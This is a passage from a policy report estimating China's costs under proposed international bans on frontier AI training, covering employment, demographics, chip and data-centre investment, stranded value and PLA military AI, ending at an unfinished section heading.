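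In October the State Council's General Office published guidelines on AI and employment. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that they give priority to using AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and call for caution about how widely and quickly it is used in labour-intensive industries. The full Chinese text also requires officials who review certain AI projects that could cause large job losses to assess the employment risk, and says companies should consider a "buffer period" in which they warn affected staff and help them move to other work.

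Courts have also protected workers from being replaced by AI. A Beijing ruling in 2025 held that employers may not dismiss people solely to replace them with AI. iXBT reported that a Hangzhou court in 2026 found a dismissal unlawful after a company had automated the post, and China.com.cn reported double compensation for another worker who lost a job to AI. These rulings help people who already have jobs more than the young, since a graduate who is never hired because software now does the junior work cannot challenge a dismissal.

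Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily that the risks are manageable if technology advances gradually enough for workers to retrain and change industries. Zhang was not discussing a ban and thinks China can cope with AI anyway. But a ban would make gradual progress more likely, since no new model could suddenly automate another set of office jobs.

A ban would bring only limited relief from job displacement, because much of the displacement in the next few years will come from models that firms already have but don't yet use well. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that just over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025. A ban on training new models would not stop the rest from adopting existing ones.

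The government can also slow the use of AI at home without a treaty, as the October guidelines try to do, but it cannot on its own stop foreign competitors from using better AI to undercut Chinese firms. A worldwide ban would remove that pressure, which is the best argument that a ban would help Beijing with jobs. It would help less if exporters of AI hardware were laying off engineers at the same time.

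China still had more than 15 million births in 2015, and those children will turn 20 in 2035, so plenty of young people will enter the job market each year until then. Half as many children were born in 2025, and they will turn 20 in 2045. China would therefore lose least from a pause in AI in the next ten years, while the young need jobs, and much more from the 2040s, when employers will struggle to find young workers.

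### The alternatives in size

China has other ways to cope with a smaller workforce, and later retirement is the easiest to measure. The government has begun to raise the retirement age, which for men will go from 60 to 63 by 2040. Each of the large birth-year cohorts now reaching 60 probably has about 18 million surviving members. If the age rose by two years by 2035 and a third of those affected stayed at work as a result, China would gain about 12 million workers.

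The true number could be lower. Harvard International Review says the government expected later retirement to have a negligible effect. Zang notes that the reform does little for rural and informal workers, who have poor pensions and often do physically demanding jobs. It could also reduce births further, since women would have less time to care for grandchildren and elderly parents.

China could also move people from farms to better-paid work in cities. If 20 million people moved by 2035 and each produced three times as much as before, each move would add two-thirds of an urban worker's output. The total gain would equal the output of about 13 million urban workers. Rhodium Group thinks spending on migrant workers would bring the highest return of any investment Beijing could make in people, but sees no sign that the government will speed up efforts to give them equal pensions.

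Education may matter more than either. The average schooling of working-age people rose by about a year between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, as younger people with more schooling replaced those who retired. If that happens again, and each year of schooling raises a person's output by 8%, the gain by 2035 would be equivalent to adding some 49 million workers. Economists commonly use returns of about that size, but graduates in jobs that don't require a degree, such as delivering meals, will not produce 8% more for each year at university. Halving the estimate seems prudent while so many graduates are out of work.

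| Measure | Equivalent workers by 2035 | Needs more capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 24–49 million | No |
| Humanoid robots, Barclays' upper bound | 22 million | Yes |
| Moving from farms to cities | 13 million | No |
| Later retirement | 12 million | No |
| More industrial robots | 7–12 million | No |

These figures depend on rough assumptions and partly overlap. Even so, the measures that don't need better AI add up to at least 56 million workers, well above the 37 million that Barclays expects China to lose. China could probably manage the next decade of ageing with the technology it has.

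Most of the other responses to an ageing workforce, such as later retirement, would go ahead with or without a ban. Their contribution to GDP therefore does not offset what China would lose by giving up humanoid robots. They would reduce that loss only if a ban led the government to do more of them, for example by raising the retirement age faster.

Later retirement helps pension finances more directly than robots of any kind, because people who work longer pay into the system for more years and draw on it for fewer. In 2025, China spent 2.9 trillion yuan, or 10.1% of general budget spending, on filling the gap in its social security funds. Robots raise output but bring in no pension contributions, so to raise money from them the government would have to tax the companies that own them or the customers who buy what they make.

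## Chinese chips and data centres under a compute limit

A ban would leave some of China's AI data centres and chip plants with less work than their owners planned. Under the MIRI draft, the waste would be a fairly small one-time loss of perhaps 30 to 440 billion yuan, or at most about 0.3% of a year's GDP. Beijing would probably care more about its effort to make advanced chips without foreign help, because the draft would give the United States a veto over much of it.

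### Why Beijing pays for its own chips

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes how Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, which the US government banned a year later. Nvidia then sold a much weaker chip, the H20, until April 2025. That December, the Trump administration approved the more powerful H200, as McGuire recounts in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. H200 shipments had stalled by spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

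The latest rule, from November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for 15,840 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

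A Chinese company that plans around American chips cannot know whether it will still be able to get them in two years, and Beijing pays for a domestic industry partly as insurance. Suppose that making chips at home costs China 50 billion yuan a year more than importing them, and that each year there is a 10% chance of a complete cut-off, which would cost a trillion yuan. The domestic industry would then prevent an average loss of 100 billion yuan a year, twice its extra cost, so it would be worth paying for even if it never made a profit.

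The Chinese government has invested heavily in chips. Its third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan in capital, about as much as the first two combined. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a separate state fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and quantum computing, and notes that provinces and state-owned firms invest alongside private companies through many funds of their own. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip production sped up as American controls tightened. The controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to accept inferior domestic chips, but they were not the only cause, since the government had already set up its first chip fund in 2014.

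### Chip plants and memory plants

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI, which tracks computing capacity, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion. Two new versions, the Ascend 960DT and 960PR, are due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the training version will arrive three quarters early, but that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand.

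SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes most of the processors. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030.

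Memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. AI chips normally need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. By a rough count, the Ascend processors need few wafers by the standards of a large plant. Each Ascend 950 contains two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer holds about 140 such pieces. If half of them work, the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would need about 30,000 wafers, or 2,500 a month.

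CXMT, the main Chinese maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is still increasing production and is two generations behind the leaders. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

Huawei has many smaller Chinese competitors. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, of which Huawei shipped about 812,000, according to IDC figures reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the listed company Cambricon shipped 116,000 each. ChinaTalk estimates that two other listed designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, have shipped only around 25,000 chips each. A ban could wipe out much of these companies' share prices, which depend on hopes of growth, while stranding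 very little equipment, because designers own few factories.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk adds up every known source of AI chips and estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
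| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

This is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers had sold worldwide. The chips inside China amount to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5% at the end of 2025 because it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and every Chinese designer except Huawei. Each share is reasonable for what it counts. The 9% matters most for stranded investment, since foreign companies own much of the equipment that Chinese firms rent.

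Smuggling is the least certain part. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's computing power by its count. Trade records also suggest that smuggling is substantial. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

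Official figures roughly agree with ChinaTalk's count. A reader of the article cited a government speech that gave China's AI computing capacity as 1,590 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to the 16-bit format, it equals the capacity of 1.6 million H100s. But *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of only 788 exaFLOPS for June 2025. Capacity probably did not double in six months, so officials may have changed what they count.

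Since 2022 the central government has steered data centres towards eight regional hubs, several of them in poorer western provinces with cheap power. Private companies now do much of the spending:

- **Alibaba** spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and 67.8 billion in the second, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. It had earlier planned 380 billion over three years.
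- **Tencent** paid out 63.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, 257% more than a year earlier, as 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026) reports. By a broader measure in 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), Tencent and Alibaba together spent 131.9 billion.
- **ByteDance**, the owner of TikTok, is private and publishes no comparable accounts. ChinaTalk treats its cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, as the largest unknown in China's rented capacity.

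Alibaba and Tencent both expect their spending to stay very high through 2027 and then fall. After the November rule, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might reduce its long-term computing targets. So even without a ban, these companies may give up some of the computing investment they would lose under one.

### What each version would do to the hardware

| | Narrow ban | MIRI draft | Strict ban |
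|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | Runs without frontier training | Runs under inspection | Runs only if inspectors can check it, until the chips wear out |
| AI chip plant | Unaffected | Makes existing designs under monitoring, perhaps with a cap | Switches to other chips or closes |
| Memory plant | Unaffected | HBM production monitored | HBM production loses its main use; ordinary memory continues |
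| Chip research programme | Unaffected | Better AI chips and fabrication methods restricted | Better AI chips and fabrication methods restricted |

A narrow ban would leave chip research unaffected, because it limits only the training of models.

Under the MIRI draft, owners of large clusters would have to register every chip, with serial numbers where available. The American government could then identify chips that reached China illegally. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips make up a quarter of the computing power in China. Their owners would want an amnesty before declaring them, and without one many would hide the chips or switch them off.

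Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body limit the speed of connections between chips, since training needs faster connections than running a finished model. This could hurt Huawei more than Nvidia, because Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them, as in its 384-chip CloudMatrix system. Slower connections would remove some of that advantage even for permitted work.

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM. But Epoch AI thinks Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of the company's planned output this year, uses something closer to ordinary phone memory. Inspectors might therefore want access to CXMT's ordinary memory production lines as well, which supply far more than the AI industry.

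### What a freeze would do to the catch-up effort

The MIRI draft's restrictions on chip design and fabrication research would cover most of what China's chip industry is trying to do: SMIC's next two processes, CXMT's next generations of HBM, and Huawei's plan to stack layers of circuits, a technique that should reach the Ascend series in 2030.

The rule on chipmaking machines would go further than American export controls. The Executive Council would have to agree even to domestic sales, so a Chinese toolmaker could not sell SMIC an etching machine for AI chips without American consent, which it does not need today. China would get the same veto over American sales but would have less use for it, because American companies already have access to the best equipment.

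Members could still trade machines for making other chips without restriction. Many of these machines can make both phone and AI processors, so the two governments would probably argue about almost every large order.

The freeze would also stop Nvidia and TSMC, and China might gain from that. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 on paper, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times next year. In 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and nine times as much computing power for each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives:

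- Without a freeze: 11 × 9 = 99, so Huawei would produce about 1% of Nvidia's computing power
- With chip designs frozen at 2026 levels: 11 × 3 = 33, so Huawei would produce about 3%

The second figure assumes that CXMT could still expand production with its existing methods, for which it would need machines and therefore American consent.

A cap on chip output might also suit China. Including Huawei's 2026 production, the country will have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents on its territory. If the council let each country add 30% to its installed chips each year, China could make or buy about 810,000 more, close to Huawei's present output. Nvidia would have to cut its production by roughly half. The council might choose a less generous formula, but China could veto it.

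### Calculating stranded value

A simple formula estimates how much equipment a ban would waste:

stranded value = remaining book value × share of capacity no longer allowed to run − value in other uses

Book value is what the equipment cost minus the part its owner has already written off. Take an invented cluster that cost 100 billion yuan, is two years into a five-year life and may still run 70% of its capacity:

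- Remaining book value: 100 × 3/5 = 60 billion yuan
- Share no longer allowed to run: 30%
- Loss before resale: 60 × 0.30 = 18 billion yuan

If the owner could sell or reuse the idle part for 5 billion, the stranded value would be 13 billion.

The formula may overstate the loss because a ban would also slow obsolescence. Companies often replace working chips when much better ones appear. If the ban led the owner to scrap this cluster after seven years instead of five, the permitted 70% would run for five more years instead of three. That equals 3.5 years at full capacity, compared with 3.0 without the ban. The chips might not last that long, but a shortage of new ones would give owners a good reason to keep them running.

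### A range for China

Nobody seems to have published the book value of China's AI data centres, so it has to be estimated from spending or from the number of chips. Rhodium Group puts 2025 investment in AI infrastructure and chips at 472 billion yuan. This estimate assumes 300 billion for 2024 and 800 billion for 2026, based on what Alibaba and Tencent are spending. If the assets are depreciated over five years, about 1.2 trillion yuan would remain on the books at the end of 2026.

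An estimate based on the number of chips is lower. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 (210,000 yuan) per H100, the 2.7 million H100-equivalents in China would cost about 570 billion yuan. If chips make up 60% of the cost of a data centre, and owners have already written off a third of that full cost, the remaining value is around 630 billion yuan. The calculation below uses a range of 600 billion to 1.2 trillion yuan.

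The share that would stand idle is harder to judge. A second ChinaTalk article, which estimates from demand, puts China's minimum need at 558,000 H100-equivalents, including 128,000 (23%) for training. A narrow ban could idle at most that 23%, and much of it could run existing models instead. Tencent's president says the infrastructure the company is building can both train new models and serve users, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). The higher shares for the other versions allow for smuggled chips and for sites that Beijing would not open to inspectors.

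This report assumes that the equipment chip and memory plants use for AI is worth 100 to 300 billion yuan, and that half the value of any idle equipment could be recovered by using it to make other chips. Up to half of the AI equipment would be idle under the MIRI draft, and all of it under the strict ban.

| | Data-centre capacity idled | Part of idle value recovered | Data-centre loss (billion yuan) | Plant loss (billion yuan) | Total (billion yuan) |
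|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | 0–23% | Half | 0–140 | 0 | 0–140 |
| MIRI draft | 10–40% | Half to a quarter | 30–360 | 0–75 | 30–440 |
| Strict ban | 30–70% | A quarter to none | 135–840 | 50–150 | 185–990 |

Even the highest figure is about 0.7% of one year's GDP. Under the MIRI draft, China would probably lose more from falling exports of AI hardware, which could cost 0.7% to 0.9% of GDP in the first year alone.

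The loss would grow if the ban came later. If Chinese companies keep investing 800 billion yuan a year, the book value will rise from 1.2 trillion at the end of 2026 to about 1.75 trillion by mid-2028. A ban signed before then would also save some of the money companies have not yet committed.

### Whether past spending should count

China cannot recover what it has already spent, whether it signs or not, so that money should not affect the decision. The relevant loss is what the equipment would still have earned. Book value is a rough estimate of this and can be too high or too low. Alibaba expects its AI investments to pay for themselves within three years. On that basis the invented cluster would earn 33 billion yuan a year, or 100 billion over its remaining life, and losing 30% of its capacity would cost 30 billion instead of 18 billion. If demand for AI fell short of expectations and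 the cluster could earn only 20 billion more, the same restriction would cost 6 billion.

Some consequences of past spending are still to come, and they should count towards what China would give up. Job losses are the smallest of these, because data centres need few staff once they are running and chip companies employ far fewer people than older industries do.

Local debt is more serious. A province that borrowed to build a computing hub has to repay the loan even if the hub stands idle. A default would mostly move the loss from the province to its lenders, so adding the whole debt to the stranded value would count the same loss twice. There would be an extra cost if, for example, banks then stopped lending to other local projects or the central government had to rescue the province.

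China's leaders have spent years calling for self-reliance, so they would also look weak if they accepted American control over Chinese chipmaking. Officials who built careers on the policy would resist. This might delay a decision more than prevent one, since the government has reversed a major policy quickly before. In December 2022 it dropped most of its zero-Covid policy within weeks, after defending it for almost three years.

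### Less to strand, or a dependence frozen in place

A compute limit would waste far more American investment than Chinese, because China has much less AI equipment that would go unused. The five largest American data-centre companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, about eight times as much as all the chips inside China, according to Epoch AI. This difference would make a ban easier to accept for Chinese leaders who judge it by how it changes their position against the United States, though it would not reduce China's own loss.

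The opposing argument is that China is about to end its dependence on foreign chips and would be foolish to stop now. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, predicts that China will end that dependence for ordinary memory by 2027, for advanced HBM by 2028 and for AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba says its own chips will be able to support the training of very large models from early 2027. But Epoch AI and McGuire think Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stay three to four years ahead until at least 2030.

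These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because matching Nvidia is much harder than making enough chips for China's own needs. A ban would make meeting those needs easier, since without frontier training China would mainly need chips to run existing models. Tencent's managers say that domestic chips already do this efficiently. Huawei's chips may also be closer to Nvidia's in performance per dollar than in speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more when a model is generating text.

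Huawei can probably make about 990,000 Ascend chips this year with Chinese memory, which have the nominal computing power of about 500,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's minimum estimate of what China needs to run its models is the equivalent of 430,000 H100s. Huawei's weaker software would reduce the chips' actual performance, and demand is growing quickly, but a few years of production at this rate would still meet much of the demand.

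China would therefore give up more bargaining power than independence in everyday AI. If the ban collapsed, the United States would restart with far more chips and better factories, and China would have lost years it could have spent narrowing the gap in chipmaking. Imports under the treaty would not prevent that disadvantage.

Changing two clauses would remove much of this loss. One change would let Chinese toolmakers sell to Chinese plants under monitoring, without the council's approval. The other would allow research on fabrication methods that another member already uses. Washington would have reason to object, because more Chinese chip plants would shorten the time China needed to build a dangerous model if it broke the agreement.

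## Military modernization and intelligentized warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) could use existing models for most of what it now wants from AI. Under a ban, it would mainly give up future tools for cyberattacks and strategic advice. That would be a real loss, but it might not weaken China relative to the United States, which is ahead and would have to give up the same tools.

### The idea and the timetable

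Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown's CSET, describes intelligentization as the last of three overlapping stages of military modernization. Mechanization gives the military modern equipment, informatization links that equipment through networks and data, and intelligentization uses AI to interpret the data and act on it faster.

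The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" and admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, explains the theory behind the idea, which is that success in any kind of fighting depends on having better information than the enemy. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and of ways to counter them. Nishanth P also notes in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare* that the plan emphasizes networked information systems.

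The PLA calls its main operating concept "multi-domain precision warfare." According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), satellites, aircraft, ships and radars would feed data into one network. AI would search the data for weak points in the American system, such as a communications relay that many units depend on. Commanders would then attack those points with whichever missile unit, ship or cyber team was best placed.

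China has published three goals for its military: to speed up all three stages of modernization together by 2027, to basically complete modernization by 2035, and to have "world-class" forces by 2049. The U.S. Department of Defense thinks Beijing expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. This includes being able to deter or restrain the United States, partly with nuclear weapons, and to keep other countries from taking advantage of the war.

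A ban that began in 2027 would hardly affect the PLA's first modernization deadline, because the PLA would meet that deadline with equipment it already has or has ordered. The ban would mainly hurt its plans for 2035 and mid-century.

### What the PLA is buying

The best public evidence comes from the PLA's requests for proposals. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024 and read a large subset. They looked at command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots and vehicles to later studies.

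Many of the PLA's requests are for AI that can find or track things, such as by picking a submarine out of ocean noise, combining data from several sensors to track ships, or working out a satellite's orbit. Others concern decisions. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for software to predict how political events would develop. The PLA also asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would draw on video, audio and text in at least ten languages.

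These documents show what the PLA wants, which may be quite different from what its units use. Most of the projects have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so many are probably experiments. The sample includes no classified purchases or major weapons systems.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines who wins the contracts, using 2,857 award notices from the same two years. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won at least two. State-owned firms and research institutes dominate the top of the list, but newer suppliers, most of them private, won 764 contracts, more than either of the established groups. An earlier CSET study found 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The PLA almost certainly buys more AI now, but the studies counted differently, so the figures can't be used to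 calculate a growth rate.

The PLA relies on commercial developers for large language models. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) summarises procurement records that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November 2026. The PLA had sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for cyber training, including practice in "intelligent attack". It had also explored using these and other Chinese models on isolated networks to write software and run AI agents. The committees' chairmen had a reason to stress the military links because they want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, but the tenders Probasco and colleagues read also include requests for DeepSeek.

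Some Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems with the help of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). A ban would therefore leave the PLA without new American models to learn from, a loss that would not appear in any Chinese budget.

### Obstacles that Chinese officers name

The PLA would have trouble using more capable AI even without a ban. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but feared that the PLA was behind in developing and fielding it. They worried about untrustworthy AI, insecure networks and communications that might fail in a hard-fought war. CSET also lists problems that may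 be particular to the PLA, including poor management of military data, a lack of high-end sensors, and weak testing standards.

The articles are older than today's language models, so their writers may have changed their minds about how far to trust AI, but the complaint about data has lasted. In August 2026 the news site InternetUA, relaying Bloomberg, described an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who runs the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wants AI to draw up the best plan and automate some decisions in real time, but argues that the PLA must first gather enormous amounts of data on combat.

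That is difficult for a military that has not fought in decades. The PLA tries to make up for it with war games and "blue forces", units that imitate American equipment and tactics in exercises. Both can produce plenty of data, but a model trained on that data will learn how Chinese officers think Americans fight.

Probasco and colleagues argue that Chinese leaders want decision aids partly because they don't trust their officers' judgement. But these officers supply the records the software would learn from. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) lists falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and false proficiency reports among the effects of corruption in the PLA. A planning system that treated such records as accurate might send into battle units whose reported readiness was mostly false.

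Jones and colleagues based their assessment partly on interviews with operators from six places, including Taiwan, Japan and India, who have dealt with the PLA directly. They also describe a command system in which a political commissar shares authority with the military commander, which could slow decisions in a war. Faster software would help little if the two then had to agree on what to do. Even without a ban, these problems would make the PLA slow to benefit from better models, so it would lose less under one, at least for the first few years.

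### Which uses depend on better models

Military uses of AI differ greatly in how capable a model they need.

| Use | Examples | What it needs | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models on weapons | Target recognition, torpedo guidance, drone swarms | A specialised model that is cheap to train | Kept; a strict ban could limit chips |
| Planning and intelligence | Satellite image analysis, translation, war games | A good general model, already available | Mostly kept; improvements delayed |
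| Cyber operations and strategic advice | Finding unknown software flaws, judging how an enemy will react | A model at or beyond the frontier | Largest loss |

A drone that recognises tanks needs only a small model. Suppose that engineers train one with 100 million parameters on a billion images, and that the model divides each image into 200 patches. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each patch:

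6 × 10^8 × (10^9 × 200) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about an eightieth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require developers to report a training run. Sixteen H100s could complete the training in just over five hours. Inspectors could not reliably stop such training, and advocates of a ban have little reason to try, because a tank detector will not become superintelligent.

China's opponents would also keep their small models. KRDO reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has advocated filling the Taiwan Strait with thousands of drones to stop a Chinese crossing. Each drone would cost far less than the ship or aircraft it was meant to destroy. A ban would not remove this threat to an invasion fleet or stop the PLA from using its own drones.

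The PLA can already build useful planning and intelligence systems from a language model and specialised tools. *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) covers one that Chinese researchers say analyses satellite images and works around obstacles without human help. They also say it cuts analysis time, but a test by its own developers is weak evidence of how it would perform in a war.

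This kind of work needs only modest hardware. Zhipu's GLM-5, released with open weights in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, according to Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of ten H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A Chinese headquarters could run the model on a cluster below the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents without declaring it.

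To work, a ban would have to cover larger military data centres, since a government could otherwise move forbidden training onto a base. The PLA would then have to let inspectors, some of them American, count its chips and check roughly what they were being used for. It might regard this as a greater sacrifice than giving up the banned models. American commanders would likewise object to Chinese inspectors.

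Cyber operations would suffer most from a freeze, because attackers and defenders each want a better model than the other has. The PLA would still keep considerable cyber capability. Remler judges that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, and Chinese hackers had broken into American critical infrastructure by 2024, in the Volt Typhoon campaign, when models were much weaker. But a frozen model would probably become less useful for attack over time, because defenders could run it on their own software first and fix the flaws it found. The remaining targets would be newly written code and systems that nobody had updated.

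Strategic decision systems are the most speculative use. The PLA has asked for software that would help set military objectives and forecast political tension. Existing models can summarise the news for a general, but an AI that reliably predicted how the US government would respond to a blockade would have to understand people and institutions better than experts do. Under any version of a ban, China would have to wait for such a system.

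It is doubtful that China would be safer with such a system. In CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Sam Bresnick reports that many of the Chinese defence experts he read fear that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war. Chinese generals who share that fear might welcome a limit if it also applied to the United States.

### What Chinese officers saw in Iran

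The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, showed the PLA what AI could do in a large campaign. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders manage targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the system helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days.

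The Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster. It said the Iran war was the first in which a military had used AI at every stage of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results, according to Liu in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) summarises more detailed lessons drawn by researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Xu Fangming saw a shift from a chain of people passing a target along to a "kill web", in which AI connects many sensors to many weapons. Other researchers stressed intelligence networks built before the war and large numbers of cheap weapons that can overwhelm advanced defences. They also noted that old or deliberately false data would mislead AI targeting,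 and that an enemy could attack the points the whole network depends on.

Breaking Defense notes that the researchers had put forward some of these ideas before the war and treated it as support for them. The PLA's public message was much less about technology. Its "Five Lessons", posted on social media and described by The Cipher Brief, included superior firepower, self-reliance and the danger of an "enemy within".

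The war is poor evidence that using AI wins wars. Nine months after it began, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Critics also blamed over-reliance on AI for mistaken strikes on civilians.

The AI that the Chinese writers admired in Iran existed in early 2026, and both militaries could keep AI of that standard under a ban. The United States would start with an advantage because it has a working system that its officers have used in a war. The PLA could still build its own, since much of the work is connecting sensors, databases and weapons. That work does not require a frontier model, but the PLA's services would have to share their data.

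### Absolute and relative loss

Military power differs from economic growth in one important way. A Chinese hospital benefits from better AI whatever American hospitals have, but a better missile defence is worth less if the enemy's missiles have improved as much. China's military loss therefore has to be measured twice:

absolute loss = China's capability with no ban − China's capability with the ban

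relative position = China's capability − America's capability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing forces and existing AI give the United States 100 units of military capability and China 80, and that future AI would add 30 units for the United States and 20 for China. The table shows China's relative position for each combination of choices.

| | United States stops | United States continues |
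|---|---|---|
| **China stops** | 80 − 100 = −20 | 80 − 130 = −50 |
| **China continues** | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 130 = −30 |

The top left cell is a ban that both countries obey. It assumes that inspections work and that everything except future AI stays the same. The bottom right is the no-ban baseline, which assumes that America's lead in AI becomes a military lead. In the top right, China obeys the ban while the United States cheats, or China stops on its own. In the bottom left, the United States obeys while China cheats, or the United States stops on its own. This cell assumes that China can use its new AI before the Americans notice and restart.

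China is 20 units better off if it continues developing advanced AI, whatever the United States does. But it is better off if both countries stop than if both continue. China would therefore want a ban if inspections were good enough to prevent the United States from continuing while China stopped, and no ban if it thought the inspections would fail.

Whether a ban that both sides obeyed would help or hurt China depends on who would have gained more from future AI:

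| Units added by future AI | Position with no ban | Position with a ban | China's absolute loss | Change in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China 30, United States 20 | −10 | −20 | 30 | Worsens by 10 |
| China 20, United States 20 | −20 | −20 | 20 | Holds |
| China 20, United States 30 | −30 | −20 | 20 | Improves by 10 |

China loses in absolute terms in every row, but its relative position worsens only in the top row. Chinese planners may disagree about which row is right, and the case for each depends on what China needs AI to do.

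### Offsetting American strengths, or escaping an American lead

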